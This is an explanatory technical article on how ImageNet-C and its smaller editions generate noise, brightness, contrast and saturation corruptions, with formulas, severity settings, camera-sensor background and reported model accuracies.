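# Lighting and noise corruptions in image robustness benchmarks: how they are generated and how models respond

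## What corruption benchmarks test, and where noise and lighting changes come from

A corruption benchmark tests how well a computer vision model handles imperfect images. Researchers take images with known labels, alter each one by a fixed recipe, such as adding random grain or reducing the contrast, and count how many more mistakes the model makes than on the originals. The recipe is the same for every model and doesn't change the correct labels. The best-known corruption benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Three of its 15 corruptions are kinds of noise, and two, brightness and contrast, are lighting changes.

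A model receives a colour image as an array of numbers $x_{i,j,k}$, where $i$ and $j$ give the position of a pixel and $k$ the colour channel (red, green or blue). Most image files use 8 bits per channel, so every entry is a whole number from 0 (darkest) to 255 (brightest). Corruption code usually divides these values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. Noise with a spread of 0.1 then has a spread of a tenth of the full range. A classifier is a function $f$ that takes such an array and returns a label, which for ImageNet is one of 1,000. Top-1 error is the share of test images for which the classifier's top-ranked label is wrong. On unaltered ImageNet images, AlexNet, an early deep network now used mostly as a baseline, has a top-1 error of 43.5%, and ResNet-50, a later standard model, has one of 23.9%.

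### From light to file

The names of the corruptions come from photography, and shot noise arises at the camera's sensor, a grid of photodiodes (normally one per pixel) that turn photons into electrons. Photons arrive at random moments, so the count varies between exposures even under steady light. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. Even a perfect sensor would have this noise, as Wei, Fu and colleagues point out in *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021). The paper estimates that a conventional sensor needs roughly 1,000 photons per pixel for a photograph, but receives about 10 under moonlight and 1 under starlight. Shot noise is about 3% of the signal at 1,000 photons, 32% at 10 and 100% at 1, so a dim picture would be grainy even if the electronics added no noise.

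Too much light causes clipping, because a photodiode can hold only a limited number of electrons, called its well capacity. *All You Need is RAW* (2021) places clipping at this stage, before the camera amplifies or digitises the signal. If a bright sky fills every well it covers, the differences between parts of the sky are lost, and later processing can't recover them.

A photographer who has too little light can open the aperture, lengthen the exposure or raise the gain. A wide aperture reduces depth of field and a long exposure risks motion blur, so a camera in dim light often ends up at a high ISO setting, which means a high gain. Gain multiplies both the signal and the noise already in it, including shot noise. The electronics add more noise when they convert the electrons into a voltage and read it out. Most of this is read noise, which is present even in complete darkness. Some of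 it is row noise, or banding, which shifts a whole row of pixels together and appears as horizontal stripes. The converter then rounds the voltage to a digital number, and the rounding error is quantization noise. Shot, read, banding and quantization noise are still the standard account, and *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same four.

Only shot noise depends on the light, so the mix of noise changes as a scene gets darker. Suppose a sensor has a read noise of 3 electrons. At 1,000 electrons per pixel, the shot noise is about 32 electrons and the read noise hardly matters; at 10 electrons per pixel, the two are about equal. Darkness also brings colour errors. A sensor in total darkness outputs a small positive value, the black level, which the camera subtracts. A slight error in the recorded black level is unnoticeable in daylight,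 but Mohammadi and colleagues show that it causes a visible colour cast in the shadows of very dark scenes, where denoising software may have to amplify the readings 100 or 200 times.

The sensor's output at this stage is the RAW image. It has 10 to 14 bits per pixel, or 1,024 to 16,384 levels, and its values are nearly proportional to the light. It is not yet a picture that anyone would want to look at. Each photodiode sits behind a single colour filter, so every pixel has one colour value and lacks the other two. The image signal processor (ISP), a dedicated chip in the camera, does the rest. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021), a survey of phone cameras, gives the usual sequence:

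1. The ISP subtracts the black level, fills in defective pixels from their neighbours and brightens the corners, where the lens delivers less light.
2. It interpolates the two missing colours at every pixel (demosaicing).
3. It divides each colour channel by an estimate of the colour of the light (white balance) and converts the result to a standard colour space.
4. It adjusts colours to the manufacturer's taste and squeezes the wide range of RAW values into a narrower one (tone mapping).
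5. It removes noise, applies a gamma curve, which brightens dark tones relative to light ones, and compresses the file.

The order of these steps can vary. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists denoising directly after demosaicing, and some cameras denoise twice. The final steps are more consistent. The image is converted to 8-bit values and compressed with a lossy format, usually JPEG, as in the outline in *FreqAdapt* (2026). Many phones also take a burst of frames and merge them, which removes much of the noise that a single frame would have.

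ImageNet-C applies its corruptions to ImageNet's finished image files, whereas real sensor noise passes through the ISP before the file is saved. Demosaicing spreads an error in one reading to the surrounding pixels, denoising blurs it, and the tone curve amplifies it in the shadows. Wei and colleagues model noise in the RAW image to avoid these effects. Noise that a program adds pixel by pixel to a finished image skips the ISP and goes through only a final round of JPEG compression.

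Darkening an image file also differs from reducing the light in the scene. Halving the light halves the RAW values, but after a typical gamma curve (an exponent of 1/2.2), the values in the file fall only to about 73% of what they were. Halving the file's values therefore simulates a considerably larger loss of light. Even the "clean" images in these tests contain noise and exposure errors from the cameras that took them, because "clean" means only that nobody has altered them since.

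### Average damage and worst-case damage

Much of the literature on robustness in vision is about something else, namely adversarial perturbations: small changes that somebody computes in order to fool a particular classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich complain that "robustness" had become nearly a synonym for resistance to these, and they set two expressions side by side. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of images $x$ with labels $y$, and $C$ a set of corruptions $c$, each with the frequency at which it occurs in the world. Corruption robustness is then (with a misplaced bracket of the printed version put right)

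$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right].$$

In words: draw a corruption at random, apply it to a random image, and ask how often the classifier still gives the right label. For adversarial robustness they write

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big),$$

where $\delta$ is an array that someone adds to the image and $b$ is a small budget that limits its size, as the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures it. The expectation has become a minimum. The attacker looks at $f$ and picks whichever permitted $\delta$ hurts it most. (Read literally, the formula has one $\delta$ for all images. Attackers commonly compute a fresh one for each image, which can only push the accuracy lower.)

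So you can't infer much about one number from the other. A classifier can do well on average over random grain and still fail on a change too faint to see, because random grain will almost never match the one pattern that an attacker would compute. Conversely, a classifier can withstand adversarial changes and still fail on corruptions, because the budget $b$ keeps adversarial changes small, whereas a corruption may severely degrade the image. An average also hides isolated failures. A classifier that scores 0% under one of 75 corruptions and 80% under the other 74 still averages about 79%.

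The definition in the first expression weights each corruption by how often it occurs, but ImageNet-C's summary score gives all 15 the same weight. Impulse noise therefore counts as much as a change in brightness, though most cameras presumably encounter brightness changes far more often. The score is better read as an average over a chosen list of corruptions than as a forecast of accuracy in use.

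Before ImageNet-C existed, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) tested a commercial image-labelling service with noisy pictures in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*. They used impulse noise, which makes randomly chosen pixel values fully dark or fully bright, and raised the share of affected values in steps of 5 percentage points until none of the returned labels matched the original ones. On 100 ImageNet pictures this took 14.25% on average, and 35% was always enough. For 40 portraits, the service stopped finding the face at 23.8% on average. Applying a simple noise filter before sending the pictures to the service mostly restored the original output. Because the researchers added noise until the service failed, as an attacker would, these figures measure the noise needed to cause failure, not accuracy. They also describe the service on only one day in April 2017. Two years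 later, *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) described it as more robust to perturbations, although rotating a picture could still change its labels.

### How ImageNet-C is built

Tests like that one each used different images, noise strengths and criteria for failure, so nobody could compare their results. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a fixed set of corruptions that would stop researchers from changing the criteria or reporting only their best results. They sorted 15 corruptions into four categories: noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic deformation, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each comes at five severity levels, from barely visible to severe, which makes 75 altered versions of the ImageNet validation images, which researchers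 keep out of training. Corruptions with a random element, such as fog, are generated separately for each image.

The finished images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Adding the same noise in memory and feeding the result straight to a model is therefore a slightly different test.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply smaller editions, including CIFAR-10-C, which uses images of 32 × 32 pixels. In an earlier version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), they found that results on such small images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

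The benchmark's most important rule is that models should not train on its corruptions, because it is supposed to measure how they handle damage that is new to them. In earlier work, networks fine-tuned on one kind of distortion, or even one kind of blur, did not become robust to others. A model trained on Gaussian noise could thus score well on Gaussian noise without being much more robust to other corruptions. The 2018 version forbids training on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version only discourages it and asks researchers to declare it, and expressly allows training on other distortions, such as uniform noise. Uniform noise is hard to separate clearly from the test corruptions, since it looks much like Gaussian noise to the eye and presumably to a network.

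Researchers can tune a method on four extra corruptions, one for each category, and keep the 15 for the final test. The extras are speckle noise (grain that is stronger where the picture is brighter), Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturate (colours made more or less vivid). The 2018 version also let people train on the extras, while the 2019 version offers them for validation.

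The rule made sense when nearly everyone trained on ImageNet alone, but it is much harder to apply to a model trained on data from the open web. *LAION-C* (2025) argues that web-scale datasets already contain most of the ImageNet-C corruption types, so a high score may reflect robustness or just familiarity, and that scores on the old benchmarks are close to their ceiling. The paper introduces six new distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to web-trained models, and finds that strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini, have considerable trouble with them. Its examples of familiar corruptions are blur and JPEG artefacts. Dark and grainy photographs are surely common on the web too, but independent Gaussian noise added to a finished file may be rarer, so the argument is somewhat weaker for that corruption.

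ImageNet-C has no lighting category. The table below lists the corruptions related to light and noise, which are spread across its categories. The causes in the third column come from Hendrycks and Dietterich, and the fourth column is an inference from how cameras work.

| Corruption | Category | Cause in the world | Nearest point in a camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Noise | Low light | Read noise |
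| Shot noise | Noise | Light comes in discrete units | Arrival of photons |
| Impulse noise | Noise | Bit errors | After digitisation; dead or stuck photodiodes look similar |
| Speckle noise | Noise (extra) | None given | Uneven sensitivity from pixel to pixel |
| Brightness | Weather | Strength of daylight | Scene light and exposure |
| Contrast | Digital | Lighting, and the object's colour | Scene light and tone mapping |
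| Saturate | Digital (extra) | Photo editing | Colour adjustment |

Papers often report one figure per category, which mixes lighting changes with other corruptions. A "weather" figure averages brightness with snow, frost and fog, which cover or veil the object and can hide what it is. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog obscures an object's class more often than brightness does. A "digital" figure mixes contrast with pixelation and JPEG damage. Only the separate results for brightness and contrast show how models respond to lighting.

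ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, so it leaves out ordinary night-time photographs, which combine low light, noise and often motion blur. Its description of Gaussian noise links the noise to dark scenes, but the benchmark adds it without darkening the images.

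## Synthetic noise: Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle

Each of ImageNet-C's noise functions is a few lines of Python. They divide the image's values by 255, apply the noise, clip the results to the range 0 to 1 and multiply by 255 again. The formulas and settings below follow the copy of the code in YAMLE, a machine-learning library. The header of that copy lists three changes to the original (support for other image sizes, the removal of an adversarial attack and a new way of computing motion blur), none of which alters the noise formulas.

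In the formulas, $x$ is the value of one colour channel of one pixel, and $x'$ is that value after the corruption. The examples throughout use $x$ values of 0.5 (a mid-grey) and 0.05 (a deep shadow).

### The four recipes

Gaussian noise adds a random number from a normal distribution:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}(x + \sigma z), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 at severity levels 1 to 5. The code draws a new $z$ for every channel of every pixel, so the grain is coloured and the noise in neighbouring pixels is independent. The spread does not depend on brightness. At level 5, about two thirds of the draws leave the mid-grey between 0.12 and 0.88. The shadow value gets noise with the same standard deviation, which is more than seven times the value itself.

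A model's errors under Gaussian noise reflect average damage, but they also give some indication of its worst-case vulnerability to adversarial perturbations. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) start from a linear classifier, which separates right answers from wrong ones with a flat surface. If it misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image, with $\mu$ below one half, then the nearest misclassified image is at a distance of $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ from the original, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, that distance is 0.23, while a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, is 5.54 away. Neural networks are not linear, but the distances for most of the test images were close to this prediction. If a network misclassifies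 even 1% of the noisy copies of an image, there is therefore probably an adversarial example much closer to the original than those copies are.

Shot noise imitates the counting of photons:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{N}{c}\right), \qquad N \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(cx).$$

Here $c$ is the number of photons that a fully bright value stands for, which is 60, 25, 12, 5 and 3 at levels 1 to 5. The code multiplies $x$ by $c$ to get an expected count, draws a whole number from the Poisson distribution with that mean, and divides the result by $c$. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, $cx$, and dividing the count by $c$ divides the variance by $c^2$, so the noisy value has a variance of $x/c$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{x/c}$. A smaller $c$ therefore means more noise. The standard deviation for the mid-grey is 0.09 at level 1 and 0.41 at level 5; for the shadow, it is 0.03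 and 0.13. Bright areas get more noise in absolute terms but less in proportion to their brightness.

Level 5 reduces the number of colours as well as adding grain, because $N$ is a whole number. With $c = 3$, $N/c$ is always a multiple of 1/3, and clipping turns everything above 1 into 1. Each channel can therefore take only four values (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), which gives 64 colours, compared with almost 17 million in an 8-bit file. The mid-grey has an expected count of 1.5 and becomes 0 in 22% of draws, 1/3 in 33%, 2/3 in 25% and 1 in 19%. The shadow has an expected count of 0.15 and becomes 0 in 86% of draws and 1/3 in 13%, so a dark area turns into black with scattered dots.

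These photon counts aren't directly comparable to the much higher figure of about 1,000 per pixel that Wei and colleagues think a conventional sensor needs, because ImageNet-C draws its counts from the values in the finished file, which the camera's gamma curve has already brightened. The shot-noise function in Albumentations, a library of image alterations, first undoes an assumed gamma curve, then draws the Poisson counts and converts the result back, so its noise is closer to noise simulated in the RAW image.

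Impulse noise replaces values and leaves the others alone:

$$x' = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p/2,\\ 1 & \text{with probability } p/2,\\ x & \text{with probability } 1-p. \end{cases}$$

For impulse noise, the share $p$ of values replaced is 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.17 or 0.27. The code calls the "salt-and-pepper" function of the image-processing library scikit-image. In the copy of that function on Farmonaut, salt (1) and pepper (0) are equally likely by default, and the random draws cover the whole array, including the colour dimension, so the noise affects each channel separately. A grey pixel turns pink if its red channel is set to 1 and olive if its blue channel is set to 0, which is why Hendrycks and Dietterich call impulse noise a colour analogue of salt-and-pepper noise.

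A share of 27% thus damages about 61% of pixels, because a pixel stays untouched only if all three of its channels do, which happens in $0.73^3$, or about 39%, of cases. About 43% of pixels lose one channel, 16% lose two and 2% lose all three. Albumentations' *SaltAndPepper* applies the same mask to all channels, so the same share would leave 73% of pixels intact. *MNIST-C* (2019), a benchmark of corrupted handwritten digits, adapts the impulse noise of ImageNet-C to greyscale images, where each pixel has only one value and the share of corrupted values is therefore also the share of corrupted pixels.

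An impulse moves the mid-grey pixel by 0.5, up or down. It moves the shadow pixel by 0.95 if it is salt but only 0.05 if it is pepper, which hardly anyone would notice. Pixels that are not hit keep their original values, so impulse noise is relatively easy to repair from neighbouring pixels. This helps explain why a simple filter mostly restored the output of Google's labelling service in a 2017 test by Hosseini and colleagues. The service failed when an average of 14.25% of pixels were corrupted, which is between levels 3 and 4 of ImageNet-C's impulse noise.

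Speckle noise, one of the extra corruptions for tuning, scales Gaussian noise by the value itself:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}(x + x\,\sigma z), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The factor $\sigma$ is 0.15, 0.2, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.6 at levels 1 to 5. The standard deviation of speckle noise is $\sigma x$, so it grows in proportion to brightness, whereas the standard deviation of shot noise grows only with the square root of brightness. Speckle's standard deviation rises from 0.075 at level 1 to 0.3 at level 5 for the mid-grey pixel, but never exceeds 0.03 for the shadow pixel.

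The next table puts the four side by side. It gives the root-mean-square change to each example value before clipping, which for every noise except impulse is simply the standard deviation. (PSNR, the usual decibel measure of distortion, comes from the same quantity, averaged over the whole image.)

| Noise | Mid-grey (0.5), level 1 | Mid-grey, level 5 | Shadow (0.05), level 1 | Shadow, level 5 |
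|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Shot | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Impulse | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Speckle | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

At level 1, all four noises change a mid-grey by nearly the same amount, but their effects on shadows differ greatly. At level 5, Gaussian noise disturbs the shadow value more than ten times as much as speckle noise. A model's ranking across the four noises may therefore depend partly on how dark the test images are.

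### What clipping does to dark and bright areas

Clipping makes Gaussian noise brighten shadows and darken highlights on average. Without clipping, the noise would leave an area's average brightness unchanged, because the normal distribution is symmetrical. In a shadow, a negative draw can't take the value below 0, while a positive draw still raises it by the full amount. At level 5, about 45% of the values in a shadow with an average of 0.05 become exactly 0, but the others rise enough to lift the average to 0.18. A mid-grey keeps its average because clipping affects both sides equally.

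The averages after level 5 noise follow from the formulas:

| Noise | Black (0) | Shadow (0.05) | Mid-grey (0.5) | White (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Shot | 0 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Impulse | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Speckle | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Strong Gaussian noise, once clipped, lowers the picture's contrast as well as making it grainy. On average, the distance between black and white shrinks by about 30%. Impulse noise has much the same effect without clipping, because it replaces values with 0 and 1 in equal numbers and so moves every average towards the middle of the range. Shot and speckle noise leave black values unchanged, since their spread there is zero, but they darken the highlights.

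Clipping also makes the grain uneven. The spread of level 5 Gaussian noise falls from 0.38 to about 0.32 in a mid-grey and 0.24 in the shadow, so the midtones look grainiest even though the same noise is added to every tone. These side effects are slight at level 1, where the shadow average rises only from 0.05 to 0.06 and white falls to 0.97. The mild levels are therefore better for testing noise separately from lighting.

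### Why level 5 depends on the size of the image

The smaller editions of the benchmark use weaker noise. Tiny ImageNet-C has images of 64 × 64 pixels and CIFAR-10-C has images of 32 × 32, against 224 × 224 for ImageNet-C. YAMLE gives these settings for levels 1 to 5:

| Noise | 64-pixel images | 32-pixel images |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian ($\sigma$) | 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18 | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 |
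| Shot ($c$) | 250, 100, 50, 30, 15 | 500, 250, 100, 75, 50 |
| Impulse ($p$) | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.14 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 |
| Speckle ($\sigma$) | 0.15, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.35 | 0.06, 0.1, 0.12, 0.16, 0.2 |

The most severe Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, with a standard deviation of 0.10, would fall between levels 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C. The standard deviation also grows less from level 1 to level 5, by a factor of 2.5 in CIFAR-10-C compared with 4.75 in ImageNet-C. Accuracy at severity 5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the dataset.

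The settings are probably weaker because a small image has fewer pixels to average over. When each pixel has independent noise, averaging $k$ pixels divides the noise's standard deviation by $\sqrt{k}$. For example, shrinking a 224-pixel image to 32 pixels by averaging 7 × 7 blocks reduces a standard deviation of 0.38 to about 0.054 (ignoring clipping). An object in a large image therefore remains recognisable under noise that would hide the same object in a small one.

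By this rough measure, CIFAR-10-C is the harsher test, since its level 5 noise of 0.10 is nearly twice 0.054. The comparison assumes that a classifier averages over neighbouring pixels as efficiently as shrinking does, which a network that relies on fine detail won't do. Still, it shows that neither the level number nor the standard deviation alone is enough to judge how hard a noisy image is to classify.

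The same averaging can accidentally weaken a home-made test. PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a package for corrupting one's own pictures, takes arrays of 224 × 224 pixels. YAMLE applies the full-size settings to any image of 65 pixels or more. If a researcher adds level 5 Gaussian noise to a photograph 896 pixels wide and the model's preprocessing then averages it down to 224, the standard deviation drops from 0.38 to about 0.095, which is close to level 1. Adding the noise after resizing the image to the network's input size avoids this problem.

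### Stored files and fresh noise

Researchers can download the finished ImageNet-C images or run the code on their own copy of ImageNet. The downloadable images are lightly compressed as JPEGs, which affects the results more than one might expect. JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and stores the fine detail in each block less accurately than the broad shading. Random noise is largely fine detail, so even light compression changes it.

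Ford and colleagues measured how much this matters with two copies of Inception v3, an image classifier, one trained in the ordinary way and the other on images with added Gaussian noise. On level 5 Gaussian noise, the noise-trained copy got 57% of images right when the noisy images went straight to the network and only 10% on the stored JPEGs. In one example, the prediction changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%, although a person can barely see the difference between the two pictures. The next table gives both copies' accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five severity levels.

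| Noise | Ordinary training, fresh noise | Ordinary training, stored JPEGs | Noise training, fresh noise | Noise training, stored JPEGs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 40.3 | 36.6 | 67.5 | 40.3 |
| Shot | 38.7 | 34.3 | 67.5 | 38.8 |
| Impulse | 38.0 | 34.7 | 66.4 | 37.7 |

The ordinary network loses 3 to 4 percentage points on the stored JPEGs compared with fresh noise, while the noise-trained one loses 27 to 29. Noise training adds 27 to 29 points on fresh noise but only 3 to 5 on the JPEGs. The noise-trained network had apparently adapted to noise that was independent from pixel to pixel, and JPEG compression removes that independence.

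Ford and colleagues attribute the gap to compression, but resizing may account for part of it. Inception v3 normally takes images 299 pixels wide, and Hendrycks and Dietterich supply a separate Inception-sized edition of the benchmark. If the comparison used the standard 224-pixel files, the network received enlarged, coarser grain from those files and grain at its native size in the other case. The gap also appears on the mildest contrast corruption, which adds no grain. There, the ordinary network fell from 68.2% to 62.5%.

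Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer the stored files, according to their code's README, which Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)* reproduces. With these files, everyone tests on identical images, whereas fresh noise differs from run to run unless researchers fix the random numbers. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, offers a version of the dataset that users generate themselves with fixed randomness. Version 3.1.0 of that dataset corrected the order of cropping and resizing and the file encoding, so scores from the initial release may not be comparable with later ones. The stored JPEGs suit comparisons with published results, but fresh noise is better for studying noise by itself.

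CIFAR-10-C avoids the problem because Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*, released it as .npy arrays, which preserve every pixel value. Each corruption has its own file, which contains the 10,000 test images at each severity level, ordered from 1 to 5.

### Noise sequences in ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich also built a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, to measure whether a classifier's prediction stays the same when an image changes very slightly. It turns each validation image into ten sequences of more than 30 frames, one for each kind of change, including Gaussian noise and shot noise. In most sequences, each frame slightly alters the previous one, for example by shifting the picture sideways by one pixel. Noise has no natural order, so a noise sequence starts with the clean image, and each later frame adds different faint noise to that clean image.

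The score is the flip probability, the share of noisy frames whose predicted label differs from the prediction for the clean frame. Suppose there are $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, and $k_i$ is the number of noisy frames in sequence $i$ that get a different label from the clean frame. Then

$$\mathrm{FP} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{k_i}{n-1}.$$

If 3 of 30 noisy frames change the model's prediction, its flip probability is 10%. Dividing this by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate, which makes results on easy and hard perturbations more comparable.

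Flip probability doesn't take the correct label into account, so a classifier that gives every image the same label has a flip probability of zero. The metric is therefore only useful alongside accuracy. Another concern is that the sequences are stored as MP4 videos. Video compression usually discards fine detail, and the noise in these sequences is already faint.

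## Synthetic lighting: brightness, contrast and saturation

ImageNet-C changes the lighting of a picture with three operations: brightness, contrast and saturate, the last of which is an extra corruption for tuning. None of them involves random numbers, so the same picture at the same level always comes out the same. YAMLE has these settings for levels 1 to 5:

| Operation | Full-size images | 32-pixel images |
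|---|---|---|
| Brightness (amount added) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Contrast (share kept) | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 |
| Saturate (factor) | 0.3, 0.1, 2, 5, 20 | 0.3, 0.1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 |
| Saturate (amount added) | 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 | the same |

The 64-pixel images get the same settings as the full-size images, except that saturate has a factor of 30 at level 5. Small images are a good reason to weaken noise but not lighting changes, because a uniform change in brightness or contrast remains when an image is shrunk. CIFAR-10-C is therefore a milder lighting test than ImageNet-C. Its level 5 brightness equals ImageNet-C's level 3, and its level 5 contrast falls between ImageNet-C's levels 3 and 4.

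### Brightness

The brightness code converts each pixel from RGB to HSV, which describes a colour by its hue, saturation and value. The value $V$ is the largest of the three channels. The saturation $S$ is the gap between the largest and smallest channels, divided by the largest; it is 0 for any grey and 1 for a colour that lacks one channel entirely. The hue $H$ is a position on the colour circle, from red through green and blue back to red. The code adds a constant $b$ to the value and converts the pixel back:

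$$V' = \min(V + b,\ 1).$$

Since $H$ and $S$ stay fixed, a pixel's three channels grow by the same factor, $V'/V$, but that factor differs from pixel to pixel. At level 5, the value of a dark brown pixel (0.2, 0.1, 0.05) rises from 0.2 to 0.7, a factor of 3.5, and the pixel becomes (0.7, 0.35, 0.175). A pixel with a value of 0.8 would reach 1.3, but clipping limits it to 1, a factor of 1.25.

A real change of exposure multiplies the linear light at every pixel by the same factor. After a gamma curve with an exponent of 1/2.2, the values in the file also grow by a common factor, until they clip. Under that curve, the brown pixel's change corresponds to about 16 times as much light (4 EV) and the bright pixel's to 1.6 times as much (0.7 EV). No single exposure change would produce both. The result is closer to lifting the shadows in a photo editor.

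The difference is clearest in black areas, which stay black when multiplied by any factor but turn mid-grey under ImageNet-C's brightness corruption at level 5. In *RoboLight*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded a robot arm picking out silver objects from among matte black ones under programmable lamps at 140, 700 and 1,400 lux. The appearance of the silver objects changed a great deal with the light, while that of the black ones hardly changed.

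Because the code preserves saturation, it also turns faint tints in near-black pixels into strong colours. At level 5, the 8-bit pixel (5, 3, 3), which looks black, becomes roughly (132, 80, 80), a dull red. Camera noise and JPEG errors often leave such tints in dark areas, so the brightened picture may have coloured blotches that weren't visible before.

Clipping removes differences between bright pixels. At level 5, every pixel with a value of 0.5 or more ends up at 1, so a mid-grey wall and a white sheet of paper in front of it become the same white. The code clips only the value and preserves hue and saturation, so an orange pixel (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) becomes a brighter version of the same orange (1, 0.5, 0.25). A camera clips each channel separately. If overexposure doubled the same pixel's values, it would become (1, 0.8, 0.4), which is yellower and paler. Where nothing has clipped, subtracting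 $b$ from the value restores the original, apart from rounding and compression errors.

### Contrast

The contrast code pulls every value towards the average of its colour channel:

$$x' = m_k + c\,(x - m_k),$$

where $m_k$ is the mean of channel $k$ over the whole image and $c$ is the share of the deviation that remains. Even level 1 removes 60% of it. At level 5, the full range from black to white shrinks to 5% of 255, or about 13 grey levels. In a picture with a mean of 0.45, black moves up to 109 and white down to 122.

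Each channel has its own mean, so the picture fades towards its average colour rather than grey. In a photograph of a lawn with channel means of (0.4, 0.5, 0.3), a red flower of (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) becomes (0.425, 0.48, 0.29) at level 5, which is nearly the green of the grass.

In principle, this damage is reversible. Each new value lies between the old one and the mean, so nothing clips, and the means don't change. Anyone who knows $c$ can therefore measure $m_k$ on the altered picture and solve for $x$. The result is less precise than the original, because about 20 neighbouring grey levels merge into one at severity level 5, and a restored value may be off by 10 levels. JPEG compression probably does more harm than this merging, because it may round detail that has been reduced to a twentieth of its former strength down to zero. This may be why an ordinary network in Ford and colleagues' experiment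 did worse on stored JPEGs than on fresh images, even at the mildest contrast setting.

Strong contrast reduction does not imitate lighting very convincingly. Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute contrast to the lighting and to the object's colour, but black ink reflects only a small fraction of the light that white paper does, however dim or bright the lamp. At level 5 (again assuming a mean of 0.45 and the 1/2.2 curve), white corresponds to only about 28% more light than black. Uniform haze would have that effect, since it also mixes every pixel with a constant colour, but a weak lamp would not.

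### Saturate

The saturate code multiplies the saturation by a factor $a$ and adds a constant $d$, which is zero at the first three levels:

$$S' = \mathrm{clip}(aS + d).$$

Levels 1 and 2 of the saturation corruption reduce the colour in a picture and levels 3 to 5 intensify it, so the levels don't form a single scale. A muted orange with RGB values (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) becomes (0.6, 0.57, 0.54) at level 1 and almost grey at level 2. It becomes (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) at level 3 and the fully saturated (0.6, 0.3, 0) at levels 4 and 5. A curve of accuracy against severity is therefore misleading, because a model that does well on greyish pictures and badly on highly saturated ones would appear to get steadily worse as severity increases.

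The top saturation levels also add colour to grey pixels. A grey pixel has no hue, but the software must store a hue value, usually 0, which means red. Adding 0.2 to the saturation at level 5 then turns a mid-grey pixel into RGB (0.5, 0.4, 0.4).

Reducing saturation in HSV also changes how light or dark colours look. The value stays fixed, and pure blue (0, 0, 1) has the same value as white, so at level 2 it becomes (0.9, 0.9, 1). Blue lettering on a white sign would almost vanish. *Refine-IQA* (2025), which generates distorted images for training a model to judge image quality, avoids the confusion over levels by treating reduction and enhancement as two separate scales. It also has a version that changes saturation in YCbCr, a colour format with one channel for luminance (perceived lightness) and two for colour. Removing all colour in YCbCr turns pure blue dark grey, because blue contributes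 little to luminance, so the lettering stays readable.

Dividing the saturation by the scaling factor reverses a moderate reduction, apart from rounding error, but complete removal of colour and clipping at full saturation cannot be reversed. At level 5, every pixel with a saturation of 0.04 or more ends up at 1, so a pale pink and a strong red of the same hue and value become identical.

### Lighting changes that ImageNet-C lacks

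ImageNet-C's brightness corruption only brightens images, and the benchmark has no corruption for night, deep shade or underexposure. A model's brightness score is poor evidence of how it handles those conditions, because brightening loses detail in the highlights while darkening loses it mostly in the shadows. The contrast corruption only lowers contrast, although Hendrycks and Dietterich write that contrast can be high or low. None of these corruptions simulates a moved light source, a cast shadow or tinted light. Saturate comes closest to a tint, but it strengthens or weakens the colours already in the image, whereas a warm lamp shifts all colours, including white, in one direction.

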